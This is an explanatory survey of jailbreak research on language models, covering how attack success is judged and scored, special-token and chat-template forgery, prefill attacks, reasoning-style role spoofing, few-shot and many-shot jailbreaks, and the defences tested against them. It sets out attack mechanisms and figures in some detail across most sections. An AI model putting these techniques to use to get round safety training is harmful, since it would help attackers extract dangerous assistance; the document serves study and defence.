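# Special-token, few-shot and persuasion jailbreaks, and how to measure a language model's security as a whole

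## What is a jailbreak, and how is its success scored?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a harmful request its developers trained it to refuse, such as a request for a phishing email, malware or help with a chemical weapon. A commercial chatbot will usually decline such a request when it is asked plainly. A jailbreak changes the request's wording, format or surrounding text so that the chatbot complies.

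People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, and researchers have since automated much of the work. Researchers group jailbreaks that rely on the same mechanism into attack families. Special-token attacks imitate the markers that show a model who is speaking. Few-shot attacks place examples of compliance in the prompt for the model to imitate, and persuasion attacks use argument, flattery or pleading. Papers usually report an attack success rate (ASR) for each attack, which is the share of harmful requests on which it worked.

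### How a model learns to refuse

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, describe the model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every possible next token. To produce a reply, the software picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it, so the opening words have a good deal of influence over the rest. A reply that begins by agreeing tends to go on to provide the requested content, and many attacks exploit this.

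Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet and some of it objectionable. The model learns to refuse in a later stage. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) explains that this stage usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example conversations, often followed by training on preferences between replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses similar comparisons with a simpler procedure, and another variant replaces the human raters with an AI. This training often gives a model what *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls a refusal mechanism, by which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. But the training does not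 reliably delete the underlying knowledge, and the right input can outweigh the learned tendency to refuse.

Many deployed products also use filters, which are separate classifiers that screen the model's inputs or outputs. An attack on such a product has to get past the filters as well as the model's own training.

A chat model receives the whole conversation as one continuous text. The software starts with the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, then adds any earlier turns, the user's latest message, and a label that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues the text from there. This fixed format is called the chat template, and in most current models special tokens, which are reserved vocabulary items, mark where each turn begins and ends. The user normally controls only the text of their own messages. But the operator's instructions and the user's words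 reach the model as tokens in the same sequence, and only formatting and training distinguish them.

### A definition

Surveys in computer security often carry the label "SoK", for systematisation of knowledge. One of them, by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, gives a compact definition of a jailbreak. Let P be the goal, the harmful request in its plain form, which the model M would normally refuse. The attacker applies a transformation T, which might translate the goal, surround it with other text or rewrite it altogether. The model then returns a response R:

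R = M(T(P))

The jailbreak succeeds if Judge(R, P) = true, where the judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether the response R fulfils the intent of the prompt P. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) describe the same idea as a search for a token sequence for which the judge returns true when it compares the model's response with the goal.

In both versions the judge compares the reply with P, never with T(P). Xu and colleagues explain that the transformation can change the surface of the request so much that it can no longer be used to match intent. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. One of their attacks translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translated the replies back into English. Of the 50 final responses they reviewed from the open model Vicuna, 31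 merely translated the request. One request was for a letter to someone's employer containing false accusations, and the response was a garbled English version of the request. A translation is a reasonable reply to a line of foreign text, but this one fails when judged against P because it contains no letter.

The opposite arrangement can mislead in the same way. If T disguises a goal as a request for a historical overview, a harmless overview would satisfy T(P) but contain nothing the attacker wanted.

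*Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested whether a judge scores replies better when it sees the attack prompt as well as the plain request. It ran an automated detector on replies from a small model, Phi-4-mini, to goals from three jailbreak benchmarks. Adding the attack prompt to the detector's input changed its AUROC by at most 0.002. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful reply above a randomly chosen harmless one. The test covered only one detector and one target model, but it is some evidence that the plain request is enough.

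### What a judge has to check

The simplest judge is a keyword rule, which counts a response as a success if it contains none of a list of stock refusal phrases. It would count the translated sentence about the employer as a success. Chao and colleagues ran six automated judges on 300 prompts and responses and compared the results with the majority vote of three experts. The keyword rule matched the experts' verdict 56.0% of the time and wrongly counted as successes 64.2% of the responses they had marked as failures. The best of the six judges, Llama-3-70B with custom instructions, matched their verdict 90.7% of the time. The experts agreed with each other on about 95% of the jailbreak responses in the set.

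Absence of refusal is a poor criterion because a response can comply in tone and be useless in substance. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a judge around this problem. A language model first decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5 and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

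where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A compliant answer rated 3 for specificity and 4 for convincingness gets (0.5 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.625. A refusal gets zero, and so does a compliant answer with the lowest rating on both scales.

Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks tended to make models less capable, which helps explain why so many apparent successes had no useful content. That 2024 result holds less well for stronger models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models across five benchmarks. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost only 7.7%. A judge still has to check responses for substance, but developers can no longer count on a jailbreak making a model much less capable.

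### The basic success rate

With the judge in place the arithmetic is simple. For n goals, with one response each,

ASR = (number of goals for which Judge(R, P) is true) / n

If a researcher tries an attack on 50 goals and the judge counts 20 of the responses as successes, the ASR is 20/50, or 40%. This figure applies only to the variant of the attack that was tested (a version with every setting fixed) and to the model, goals and judge used.

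The success rate depends on whether it is calculated over goals or responses. Nguyen and colleagues stress that the common formula gives a fraction of goals, not responses, whereas Mazeika and colleagues define the rate for each goal as the share of test prompts that elicit the behaviour. Suppose the researcher above had sent five prompts for each of the 50 goals, and exactly one response had passed for each of 20 goals and none for the rest. The attack would have reached 40% of the goals, but only 8% of the 250 responses would have passed. Counting a goal as reached if any of K responses passes is called best-of-K, and it generally produces higher figures than a single try.

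### What the attacker is allowed to do

Every success rate assumes a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. Threat models differ mainly in access. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, like any chatbot customer. A white-box attacker has the model itself, including its parameters, and can compute how each change to the prompt would shift the probabilities of the reply. Some attacks need intermediate access, such as access to the probabilities the model assigns to its output tokens, which JailbreakBench's public leaderboard lists as a separate threat model.

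Attacks developed with white-box access can also work on models the attacker has only black-box access to. Zou and colleagues used white-box access to small open models to search for a string of tokens that would work when appended to many different harmful requests. This is an early example of a universal jailbreak, one reusable attack that works on most goals in a domain. They then tested the resulting strings on commercial systems with only black-box access. The attack succeeded on up to 84% of goals against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but on only 2.1% against Claude.

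Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot fine-tune the model or write the first words of its reply. Anyone who downloads an open model and runs it themselves can do both, so results under that assumption do not apply to them.

Attacks can also be divided into static ones, which are fixed beforehand, and adaptive ones, which the attacker changes in response to the target or its defence. Chao and colleagues argue that a proper test of a defence needs adaptive attacks. Replaying prompts developed against an undefended model gives only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate, because an attacker who knew about the defence might do better. Recent results in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, support this argument. The paper covers three Anthropic models (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable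 5.1), four attack families and 7,826 harmful goals. The models resisted most attacks. Static obfuscation, which disguises the text of a request in some fixed way, had almost stopped working, and adaptive attacks accounted for most of what still got through, so a test using only static obfuscation would have made the models look much more secure than they were.

### Four older test sets

Researchers rarely write their own goals. Most draw on a few shared lists, of which four recur constantly.

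- **AdvBench** came out with the 2023 attack by Zou and colleagues and holds 520 short requests, which a language model wrote. Souly and colleagues counted 24 that ask for bomb-making instructions, so the list is less varied than its length suggests.
- **HarmBench** (2024) has 510 goals, 400 of them text-only and the rest involving images. Some come with a passage of context, so that a search engine would be little help in answering them.
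- **JailbreakBench** (2024) pairs 100 harmful goals with 100 benign requests on the same topics, which expose a model that achieves safety by refusing too much.
- **StrongREJECT** (2024) supplies 313 prompts in six categories together with the scoring method above. Its makers chose questions with answers that a grader can verify.

The four lists overlap, so similar results on all of them are not independent findings. JailbreakBench took 18% of its harmful goals from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, and about a tenth of StrongREJECT comes from AdvBench.

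Benchmarks also become less useful as they age. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the test seems to allow. They judged nearly half of 60 widely used language-model benchmarks to be saturated. On a refusal test, saturation means that the leading models all refuse nearly every request. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, explain that such scores are of little use because items a model almost always passes or almost always fails give little information about where its limits lie.

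AIMS, a group at Stanford, keeps a bank of model responses to many benchmarks and records whether each benchmark is saturated. Its *JailbreakBench* page lists that benchmark as saturated, based on responses to five jailbreak methods. Its *HarmBench* page also lists saturation, for the 400 text goals put directly to 81 models with no attack. AdvBench looks nearly saturated too when its prompts are put directly to a model. *JailBound* (2026) reports an initial success rate of 0.9% on Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model. StrongREJECT is harder to judge because Souly and colleagues included only prompts that the major models of the day already refused, so low scores without an attack were part of the design.

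A model that refuses almost all harmful requests when asked directly can still comply under attack. *JailBound*'s two attack variants raised the AdvBench figure for the same Qwen model from 0.9% under direct questioning to 61.9% and 71.8%.

### One mechanism, or the whole system

Special-token, few-shot and persuasion attacks each test one mechanism, and there are many others. Giarrusso and colleagues sort jailbreaks into seven families, including persuasion. Xu and colleagues also use seven families but group the attacks differently.

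A company buying a model, a developer deciding whether to release one and a regulator reviewing that decision all want to know how secure the system is as a whole. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, describes tests of four leading models to find how much money an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Even for one model, the answer may differ by type of harm. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. It is unclear what a buyer could infer about either time from a 40% success rate for one persuasion attack.

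## How do special-token jailbreaks work?

Special-token jailbreaks exploit the markers in the chat template. During training, a model learns to use these markers to tell the user's words from its own. If a user can insert the markers into a message, the model may treat some of the message as part of the template, or as the beginning of its own reply.

### How the markers work

The first language models had no conversational turns. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that a model given the question "What is 1+1?" might have continued with "What is 2+2?", because it only extended the text. Users therefore wrote their prompts like a script, with a name before each speaker's lines, so that an answer became the most likely continuation. Developers later replaced these names with special tokens that the software inserts automatically.

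Imagine a template with two such tokens, START and STOP, each with its own number in the model's vocabulary. When a user asks about the height of Ben Nevis, the software builds this text:

START + user + "How tall is Ben Nevis?" + STOP + START + assistant

The model then continues from the end. In its training conversations, an assistant's reply always followed the last two items, so the model produces an answer and then a STOP. The software then hands the turn back to the user.

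This text doesn't show who put each token there. Well-designed software treats the word START in a user's message as ordinary letters, but other software converts any matching text into the reserved token, so the model receives the same number it would have received from the template. Suppose a user of this second kind of software asks for a limerick, types STOP to end the turn, then opens an assistant turn and adds the limerick's first line. In the conversation the model receives, it appears to have already begun the poem, so the most likely continuation is the second line. A jailbreak works the same way, with a harmful request and an opening that agrees to it.

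### Three attacks from 2024 and 2025

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, start from the observation that the template binds the model but not the user. They write a normal prompt as

b + r₁ + m + e + b + r₂

where b and e open and close a turn, r₁ and r₂ are the labels for user and assistant, and m is the message. One of their attacks, format mismatch, changes or omits the markers. The other, message overflow, adds a short string s after r₂, in the space reserved for the model's reply:

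b + r₁ + m + e + b + r₂ + s

They tested both on models of the time, using the 520 AdvBench goals and two judges, a keyword rule that looks for refusal phrases and a safety classifier. By the classifier's count, Meta's Llama-3 (8B) complied with none of the plain requests and with 94.1% under the strongest overflow variant, which used an uncensored model to write five openings for each goal. The figures for Claude 3 Opus were 0.0% and 48.1%. Success rates depended a lot on the judge. When the researchers removed every marker from prompts to Vicuna, the success rate was 90.6% by the keyword rule but 40.4% by the classifier, so more than half of the replies without a refusal phrase were not classified as harmful.

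*Virtual Context* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used a similar forgery to strengthen other jailbreaks. The method inserts the token that separates the user's input from the model's output, followed by an affirmative opening. The paper tested it with four existing attacks on five models, using goals from two datasets, and reported an average gain of about 40%. The method raised the success rate of Zou and colleagues' token-string attack on GPT-4 from 0% to 74.0%. But it sometimes lowered the success rate. DeepInception, which uses a fixed hand-written prompt, fell from 89.8% to 67.3% on GPT-3.5 and from 76.9% to 59.8% on Vicuna.

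These two attacks are now mostly of historical interest. *MetaBreak* (Zhu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) retested both on four newer open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), using 440 requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Plain requests succeeded 28.0% of the time on average. Virtual Context reached 34.7%, and the two versions of ChatBug reached 25.6% and 29.0%, no real improvement on plain requests.

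The overflow attack failed because the server added its own wrapper. In the limerick example, the user's text ends in the middle of a forged assistant turn. A server that follows the template then adds its own markers after that text and opens a second assistant turn. The model was probably never trained on two assistant turns in a row, and it tends not to continue the forged one. The format-mismatch attack needs an interface that accepts raw text without applying a template, and most commercial platforms have withdrawn those interfaces.

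MetaBreak mainly adds a way to make the model tolerate the disrupted structure. It averaged 62.0% on the same four models, ranging from 45.2% on Qwen-2.5 to 87.3% on Llama-3.3. The special tokens accounted for most of the gain, since the average fell to 28.6% when the researchers replaced them with random ordinary tokens. Adding MetaBreak to a persuasion attack raised that attack's average from 56.8% to 81.1%, so the two mechanisms seem to be at least partly independent.

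The 62.0% should be compared with the high baseline. SORRY-Bench includes fairly mild requests, such as drafting a lease or promoting a religion, and Llama-3.3 complied with many of these without any attack. The judge also made mistakes. Zhu and colleagues checked 50 MetaBreak replies by hand and found that 16% of the judged successes were failures and 20% of the judged failures were successes. Applying those error rates to the 62.0% average gives about 60% (0.62 × 0.84 + 0.38 × 0.20), so the errors roughly cancel out, although Zhu and colleagues conclude that the true rate is higher than reported.

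### Style can do the work of a token

Models also use cues other than markers to tell speakers apart. Ye and colleagues built role probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to estimate which role the model has assigned to each token. They trained the probes on the same web text wrapped in different role markers, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers.

They then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening that included the model's private reasoning. The reasoning text registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The average was 83% when the researchers removed all the markers and 85% when they marked the whole conversation as the user's words. The pattern held for other roles. In 200 real conversations across four open-weight models, text that sounded like a user still registered as 76% to 88% user text after the researchers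 marked it as tool output, such as a web page.

An attacker can exploit this without any special tokens. Ye and colleagues placed text in the style of a model's own reasoning inside user messages and reached about 60% on StrongREJECT across six OpenAI models, which had allowed at most 4% of plain requests and standard jailbreaks. Style mattered much more than the quality of the argument. Absurd justifications did about as well as plausible ones, but success fell from 61% to 10% when another model rephrased the text to remove the style while keeping the argument.

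In MetaBreak, by contrast, removing the special tokens removed the effect. Both results can hold if markers and style feed the same internal signal, as Ye and colleagues argue, because an attacker could then forge that signal with either one. Their study probed only four models of moderate size, so it is unclear how far this explanation applies to the largest ones.

### Why the opening of a reply matters so much

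A forged assistant turn is useful to an attacker mainly because it can contain an opening that agrees to the request. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, explain why this works. The probability of a harmful reply h to a request x can be split into two factors:

P(h | x) = P(first token of h | x) × P(rest of h | x, first token)

Safety training can bring this product close to zero by reducing only the first factor. The second factor can stay close to one, in which case the model would still write the rest of the harmful reply if something else supplied the first token.

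Qi and colleagues found several pieces of evidence that training takes this shortcut. They took base models, which had received no safety training, and started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". On 330 harmful instructions, these few words made the models look almost safe, cutting the share of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. The researchers also compared the token-by-token predictions of base models and their safety-trained versions on harmful answers. The predictions differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less afterwards.

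This is unsurprising given how models are trained. People who write example replies don't write ones that start helping with a bomb and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal gets almost no practice at recovering from a harmful opening. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful output 42.1% of the time when Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when they supplied 40.

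This also helps explain the attack by Zou and colleagues, which searches for a string that makes an affirmative opening more likely. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) and *ShallowDefend* (2026) both start from the view that safety training is concentrated in the first few output tokens, though both cite Qi and colleagues for it.

### Writing the opening directly

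Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can prefill its reply, meaning they write the first words themselves, so they don't need to forge an assistant turn. Normally the model samples its first token from P(· | x), where x is the request. With prefilling, the attacker fixes the first k tokens, and the model samples the next one from P(· | x, first k tokens).

In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) ran the largest test of these attacks so far, evaluating 50 models on 179 clearly harmful requests, most of them about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They wrote 23 kinds of opening with five variants each, which gives an attacker 115 tries per request. A reply counted as a success only if two separate judges rated it as substantial help. For a fair baseline, they also sent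 each request 115 times without an opening.

In the baseline without prefilling, repeated attempts got at least one harmful reply from DeepSeek-R1 on 83% of the requests. Other models resisted repetition much better, but prefilling worked on nearly all of them. On most of the large recent models, the most effective kind of opening succeeded on between 74% and more than 90% of requests, counting a success if any of its five variants worked. With all 115 tries, the success rate was close to 100% for nearly every model. The lowest was 75%, for Qwen3-Next Thinking. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones in the same family.

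Openings that made a generic promise to help had an average success rate of 19.6% across six representative models, compared with 47.1% for openings that named the topic and 73.7% for the best kind. If refusal depended entirely on the first few tokens, a generic promise should have done much better, so recent models seem to have some ability to recover. Some of that ability may come from reasoning, since many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, and for most of them the researchers placed the opening at the start of the reasoning.

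The placement of the opening mattered a lot for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. All the openings placed in its reasoning stage together succeeded on only 25% of requests. When the researchers bypassed that stage and wrote the opening of the final answer, the figure rose to at least 99%. With most openings, skipping the reasoning also lowered the model's score on a standard mathematics test by 10 to 54 percentage points. An attacker might not mind, because many harmful requests ask for facts and need little reasoning.

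Struppek and colleagues acknowledge that their requests were mostly general questions, not specialised technical problems, and that they did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. They also counted a reply as a success if the reasoning contained harmful instructions, even when the final answer was a refusal. That seems right for a model whose owner can read the reasoning, but it would overstate the danger of a service that hides the reasoning.

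### What the attacker needs

To forge a marker, an attacker has to know the template and have an interface that passes the marker through to the model. People who download an open-weight model have both, because they can read the template in the published files and build the model's full input themselves.

A hosted open-weight model is harder to attack. The template is public, but the host assembles the final text. The host can delete special tokens from users' messages or re-encode them as ordinary characters, and it adds its own markers around what remains. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless found that commercial hosts did not always remove such tokens, and that MetaBreak worked about as well on hosted services as in their laboratory.

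The template of a proprietary model is usually secret. Zhou and colleagues describe their attacker as black-box but assume it knows the separator token, which they concede is harder to obtain for a closed model. For the same reason, MetaBreak cannot attack a chatbot built on a proprietary model. Programming interfaces are more exposed, because many accept a conversation as a list of messages labelled by role. If a developer supplies a message labelled "assistant", the interface adds the genuine markers around it, so the developer doesn't need to know what they are. These differences in access are one reason success rates from different settings are hard to compare.

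Some hosts have restricted this route. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for its programming interface, explains that when the last message in a request has the assistant label, the reply continues directly from it. Models that do not support this prefilling return an error. Laravel News reported that Claude Opus 4.6 dropped support for prefilling, and Anthropic's migration guide lists the same restriction for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The one exception is for developers who retry a refused request on another model and pass along the partial reply. Developers can still supply earlier assistant turns that the model never wrote, which matters for few-shot attacks.

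Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes another control on conversation structure. When a record of the model's reasoning is sent back to one of Anthropic's newest models, the interface checks that the instructions, tools and messages before it are unchanged. The stated purpose is to stop competitors from copying the model's abilities, not to prevent jailbreaks, but the check shows that a host can verify parts of a conversation instead of relying on the model to detect a forgery.

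### Defences and their costs

The most direct defence is to remove special tokens from user input. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, this cut MetaBreak's average success rate from 62.0% to 26.4%, about the level of a plain request. It causes little inconvenience, since few users have a legitimate reason to type these tokens. But a model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the researchers restored most of the attack's success by replacing special tokens with the ordinary tokens whose representations were closest. The match has to be close, and on one model a slightly worse substitute cut the success rate by 33.9 percentage points. The method also requires access to the model's internal representations, so it works on open-weight models but not on proprietary ones. Ye and colleagues' results suggest a more basic limit, because removing every reserved token does not stop text that merely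 sounds like another role.

Developers can also train a model on examples of the attacks. Jiang and colleagues did this with Vicuna and reduced the success rate of every attack they tested to 6.4% or less. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, fell from 6.28 to 6.02. A shorter round of training lowered the score less but left two attacks with success rates above 30%, as measured by the classifier. Reminding the model to behave responsibly was much less effective, and the overflow attack still succeeded most of the time.

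Training on known attacks may also teach a model to recognise patterns without teaching it who is speaking. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, found that models fine-tuned to distinguish system instructions from user text often relied on shortcuts, such as the type of task or how close words were to the start of the text. More varied training examples patched individual shortcuts but did not fix the underlying problem. Changing the position numbers the model receives with each token worked better, because it marked the boundary between system and user text regardless of content. Other researchers have tried similar ways of marking every token's source. Ye and colleagues suggest using their probes to check whether such methods change how a model represents roles or only teach it more patterns.

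Another approach is to make refusal less dependent on how the reply begins. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The success rate of attacks that prefilled five tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and that of the attack by Zou and colleagues fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench. Answer quality dropped slightly. In comparisons with an older OpenAI model, a judge preferred the fine-tuned model's answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before fine-tuning.

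The template's markers can also help defend a model. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reinserts the marker for the assistant's turn partway through a reply. The model's activations at that marker separate harmful from harmless content much more clearly than those at the last word it generated, so software can use the marker's activations to decide whether to stop the reply.

*ShallowDefend* keeps the safeguard near the start of the reply but replaces the stock refusal with an assessment of the request and then a decision. An attacker who can write the start of the reply might also be able to forge the assessment. GPT-OSS often begins with a short safety analysis, and when Struppek and colleagues prefilled a fake analysis that rated the request as safe, the attack succeeded on 92.2% of goals.

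A further problem for all of these defences is that attackers can change open-weight models. Qi and colleagues raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9% with only six steps of fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. Struppek and colleagues tested versions of three recent models from which other people had already removed the refusal behaviour. These versions complied with 78.2% to 98.3% of the harmful requests without any prefilling.

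## How do few-shot and many-shot jailbreaks work?

A few-shot jailbreak prompt contains invented exchanges, called shots, in which an assistant answers harmful requests. The prompt ends with the request the attacker wants answered. A many-shot jailbreak works the same way but uses dozens or hundreds of shots. Both exploit language models' tendency to continue patterns in their input.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

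If a prompt lists English words, each followed by its French translation, a language model will translate the next English word without any instruction to do so. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, use this example to explain in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input. The model's parameters stay the same, so the effect disappears when the examples do. The input has the form

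x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, ..., xₖ, yₖ, x

where each x is a question and each y is its answer, and the model supplies the answer to the last x. In a jailbreak, the questions are harmful requests and the answers comply with them. The examples can be about other subjects than the attacker's own request, because the pattern the model continues is compliance in general.

Why would a few examples outweigh a whole stage of safety training? Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, offer a simple mathematical account. They treat the model as a mixture of two:

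P = λP_H + (1 − λ)P_S

P_H produces harmful replies, P_S produces safe ones, and λ is the weight on P_H. Safety training makes λ very small but not zero. A compliant answer to a harmful request is much more probable under P_H than under P_S, so every such answer in the prompt shifts the model's predictions towards P_H. If the log-probability of each answer is more than Δ higher under P_H than under P_S, each example multiplies the odds of P_H by more than e^Δ.

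Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.001 and each example multiplies the odds by e (about 2.7). Five examples would raise the weight on P_H from 0.1% to about 13%, and ten would raise it to about 96%. On this account, better safety training helps the defender little, because an attacker could offset a tenfold reduction in λ with only two or three more examples.

These assumptions are strong. A real model is not two separate models, and the account also requires that earlier text in the conversation has no effect on what either model would write. The account shows how a few examples could be enough to jailbreak a model, but later measurements do not follow the curve it implies.

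### From twenty examples to 256

For their In-Context Attack, Wei and colleagues took 20 harmful requests from AdvBench and obtained answers by attacking the open model Vicuna. They then placed between one and 20 of these request-answer pairs before each new request. According to the 2024 revision of the paper, GPT-4 complied with none of the AdvBench requests after one example, 1% after five, 46% after ten and 81% after 20. Vicuna complied more often, with 45% after five examples and 87% after ten.

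The small open models in the study could not take 20 examples because their context windows, the amount of text a model can process at once, were limited to 4,096 tokens. But Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes context windows growing from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more in some models by April 2024.

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used this extra room to test up to 256 shots. They generated the examples with a model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, shuffled them, and formatted them as a conversation within a single prompt. Five shots had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently on tasks ranging from insulting the user to producing violent or deceitful content. On requests for help with misuse, the rate of harmful replies was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.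 Anthropic told other developers about the attack before publishing it.

The examples had to be varied. When the goals concerned deception, examples only about discrimination failed, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as a set that included deception. Anil and colleagues therefore suggest that a long and varied enough set of examples might work as a universal jailbreak.

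### The power law

Anil and colleagues also measured how probable a given harmful reply was after each number of shots. This is more sensitive than a success rate. If the probability of a reply rises from one in a billion to one in a million, a test that samples replies will almost certainly record no successes either way. The measurements fitted a power law:

−E[log P(harmful reply | n shots)] = C n^(−α) + K

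The left-hand side is the negative log-likelihood of a harmful reply. It is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a particular harmful reply after n shots, averaged over many goals (the E), with the sign reversed. Zero would mean the reply is certain, and larger values mean it is less likely.

On the right, K is the floor that the curve approaches as the number of shots grows. C is the curve's height above that floor at one shot, and α controls how fast the curve falls as shots are added. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, where C sets the intercept and α sets the slope.

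The table shows the probabilities that the formula gives for three imaginary models, assuming that K is zero, the logarithm is natural and all goals behave alike.

| Shots | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C = 16, α = 0.5 | C = 8, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 36.8% | 13.5% | 5.9% |
| 256 | 60.7% | 36.8% | 13.5% |

Doubling C makes the model look far safer at one shot, but an attacker can cancel the change by using four times as many shots. Halving α makes no difference at one shot but a very large one at high shot counts. An attacker would need 65,536 shots against the model with the lower α to reach the 60.7% that the first model gives at 256 shots. A positive K would also help the defender by capping the probability. With K at 2, the probability could never exceed 13.5%, however long the prompt.

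These are probabilities of one particular reply. A model can usually word a harmful answer in a great many ways, so the attack's success rate may be high even when each wording is very unlikely.

The slow decline is hard to reconcile with the mixture account. If each example multiplied the odds by a fixed factor, the curve would reach its minimum after a few more examples, but the measured curves kept falling over hundreds.

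Anil and colleagues found similar power laws when they gave models examples of harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions. This is some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning applied to harmful material. If so, the vulnerability may be hard to remove without damaging an ability that users want. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had higher values of α, so they needed fewer shots, as expected if larger models are better at learning from examples.

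### What safety training changed

The formula can be used to judge a defence, because raising C only delays the attack, while reducing α enough could stop it. Anil and colleagues tracked C and α through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the standard stages of safety training. Both stages raised C, so the model became less likely to give a harmful reply without any examples. Neither reduced α, so additional shots went on raising the probability of a harmful reply as before.

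They then trained models on the attack itself. They trained one model on harmless replies to prompts with up to ten harmful shots, and tested it with up to 30. They trained another on similar prompts using reinforcement learning that penalised harmful replies. In both cases the intercept rose again, but α and K changed little.

A higher intercept may be enough to protect a model with a short context window, since the attacker could run out of room for examples. But attackers can also lower the intercept. When Anil and colleagues combined many-shot prompts with another black-box jailbreak, harmful replies became more likely at every prompt length they tested. Adding the token strings of Zou and colleagues had mixed effects, possibly because those strings work only at a particular position in the prompt.

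### Choosing the examples

Most open models in early 2024 had context windows too short for hundreds of shots. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*, tried to get similar results with eight or fewer shots in context windows of at most 8,192 tokens, though Llama-3 needed somewhat more shots. In their early trials, plain examples worked on some models but almost never on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Wei and colleagues report a 58% success rate on the same model with ten examples, so the choice of examples and the set-up evidently matter a good deal.

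In the first of the method's three parts, Zheng and colleagues built a pool of 512 demonstrations by having Mistral-7B, a model with weaker safety training, answer harmful requests. They used the same pool against every model, leaving out any demonstration that answered the request being tested.

They also inserted special tokens into the demonstrations. They took the marker that separates the user's message from the assistant's reply in the target model's template and placed it between each request and its answer, and between the steps of the answer. They expected the examples to teach the model to write harmful content after this marker.

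The last part is a search that starts with a random set of demonstrations placed before the goal. In each of 128 rounds, the software tries eight changes, each replacing one demonstration with another from the pool, and keeps the best if it makes the first word of a compliant answer at least as probable as before. Like prefilling, the search targets a weak point at the opening of the reply, but it does so by changing the demonstrations.

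The test used 50 AdvBench requests and allowed three random restarts for each. On OpenChat-3.5, Starling-LM-7B and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, either the special tokens or the search alone was enough to bring success close to 100%. Llama-2 and Llama-3 needed both. Against Llama-2, eight demonstrations with the special tokens but no search succeeded on 38% of the requests, as judged by a safety classifier. Adding the search raised this to 96%, and four demonstrations then worked just as well.

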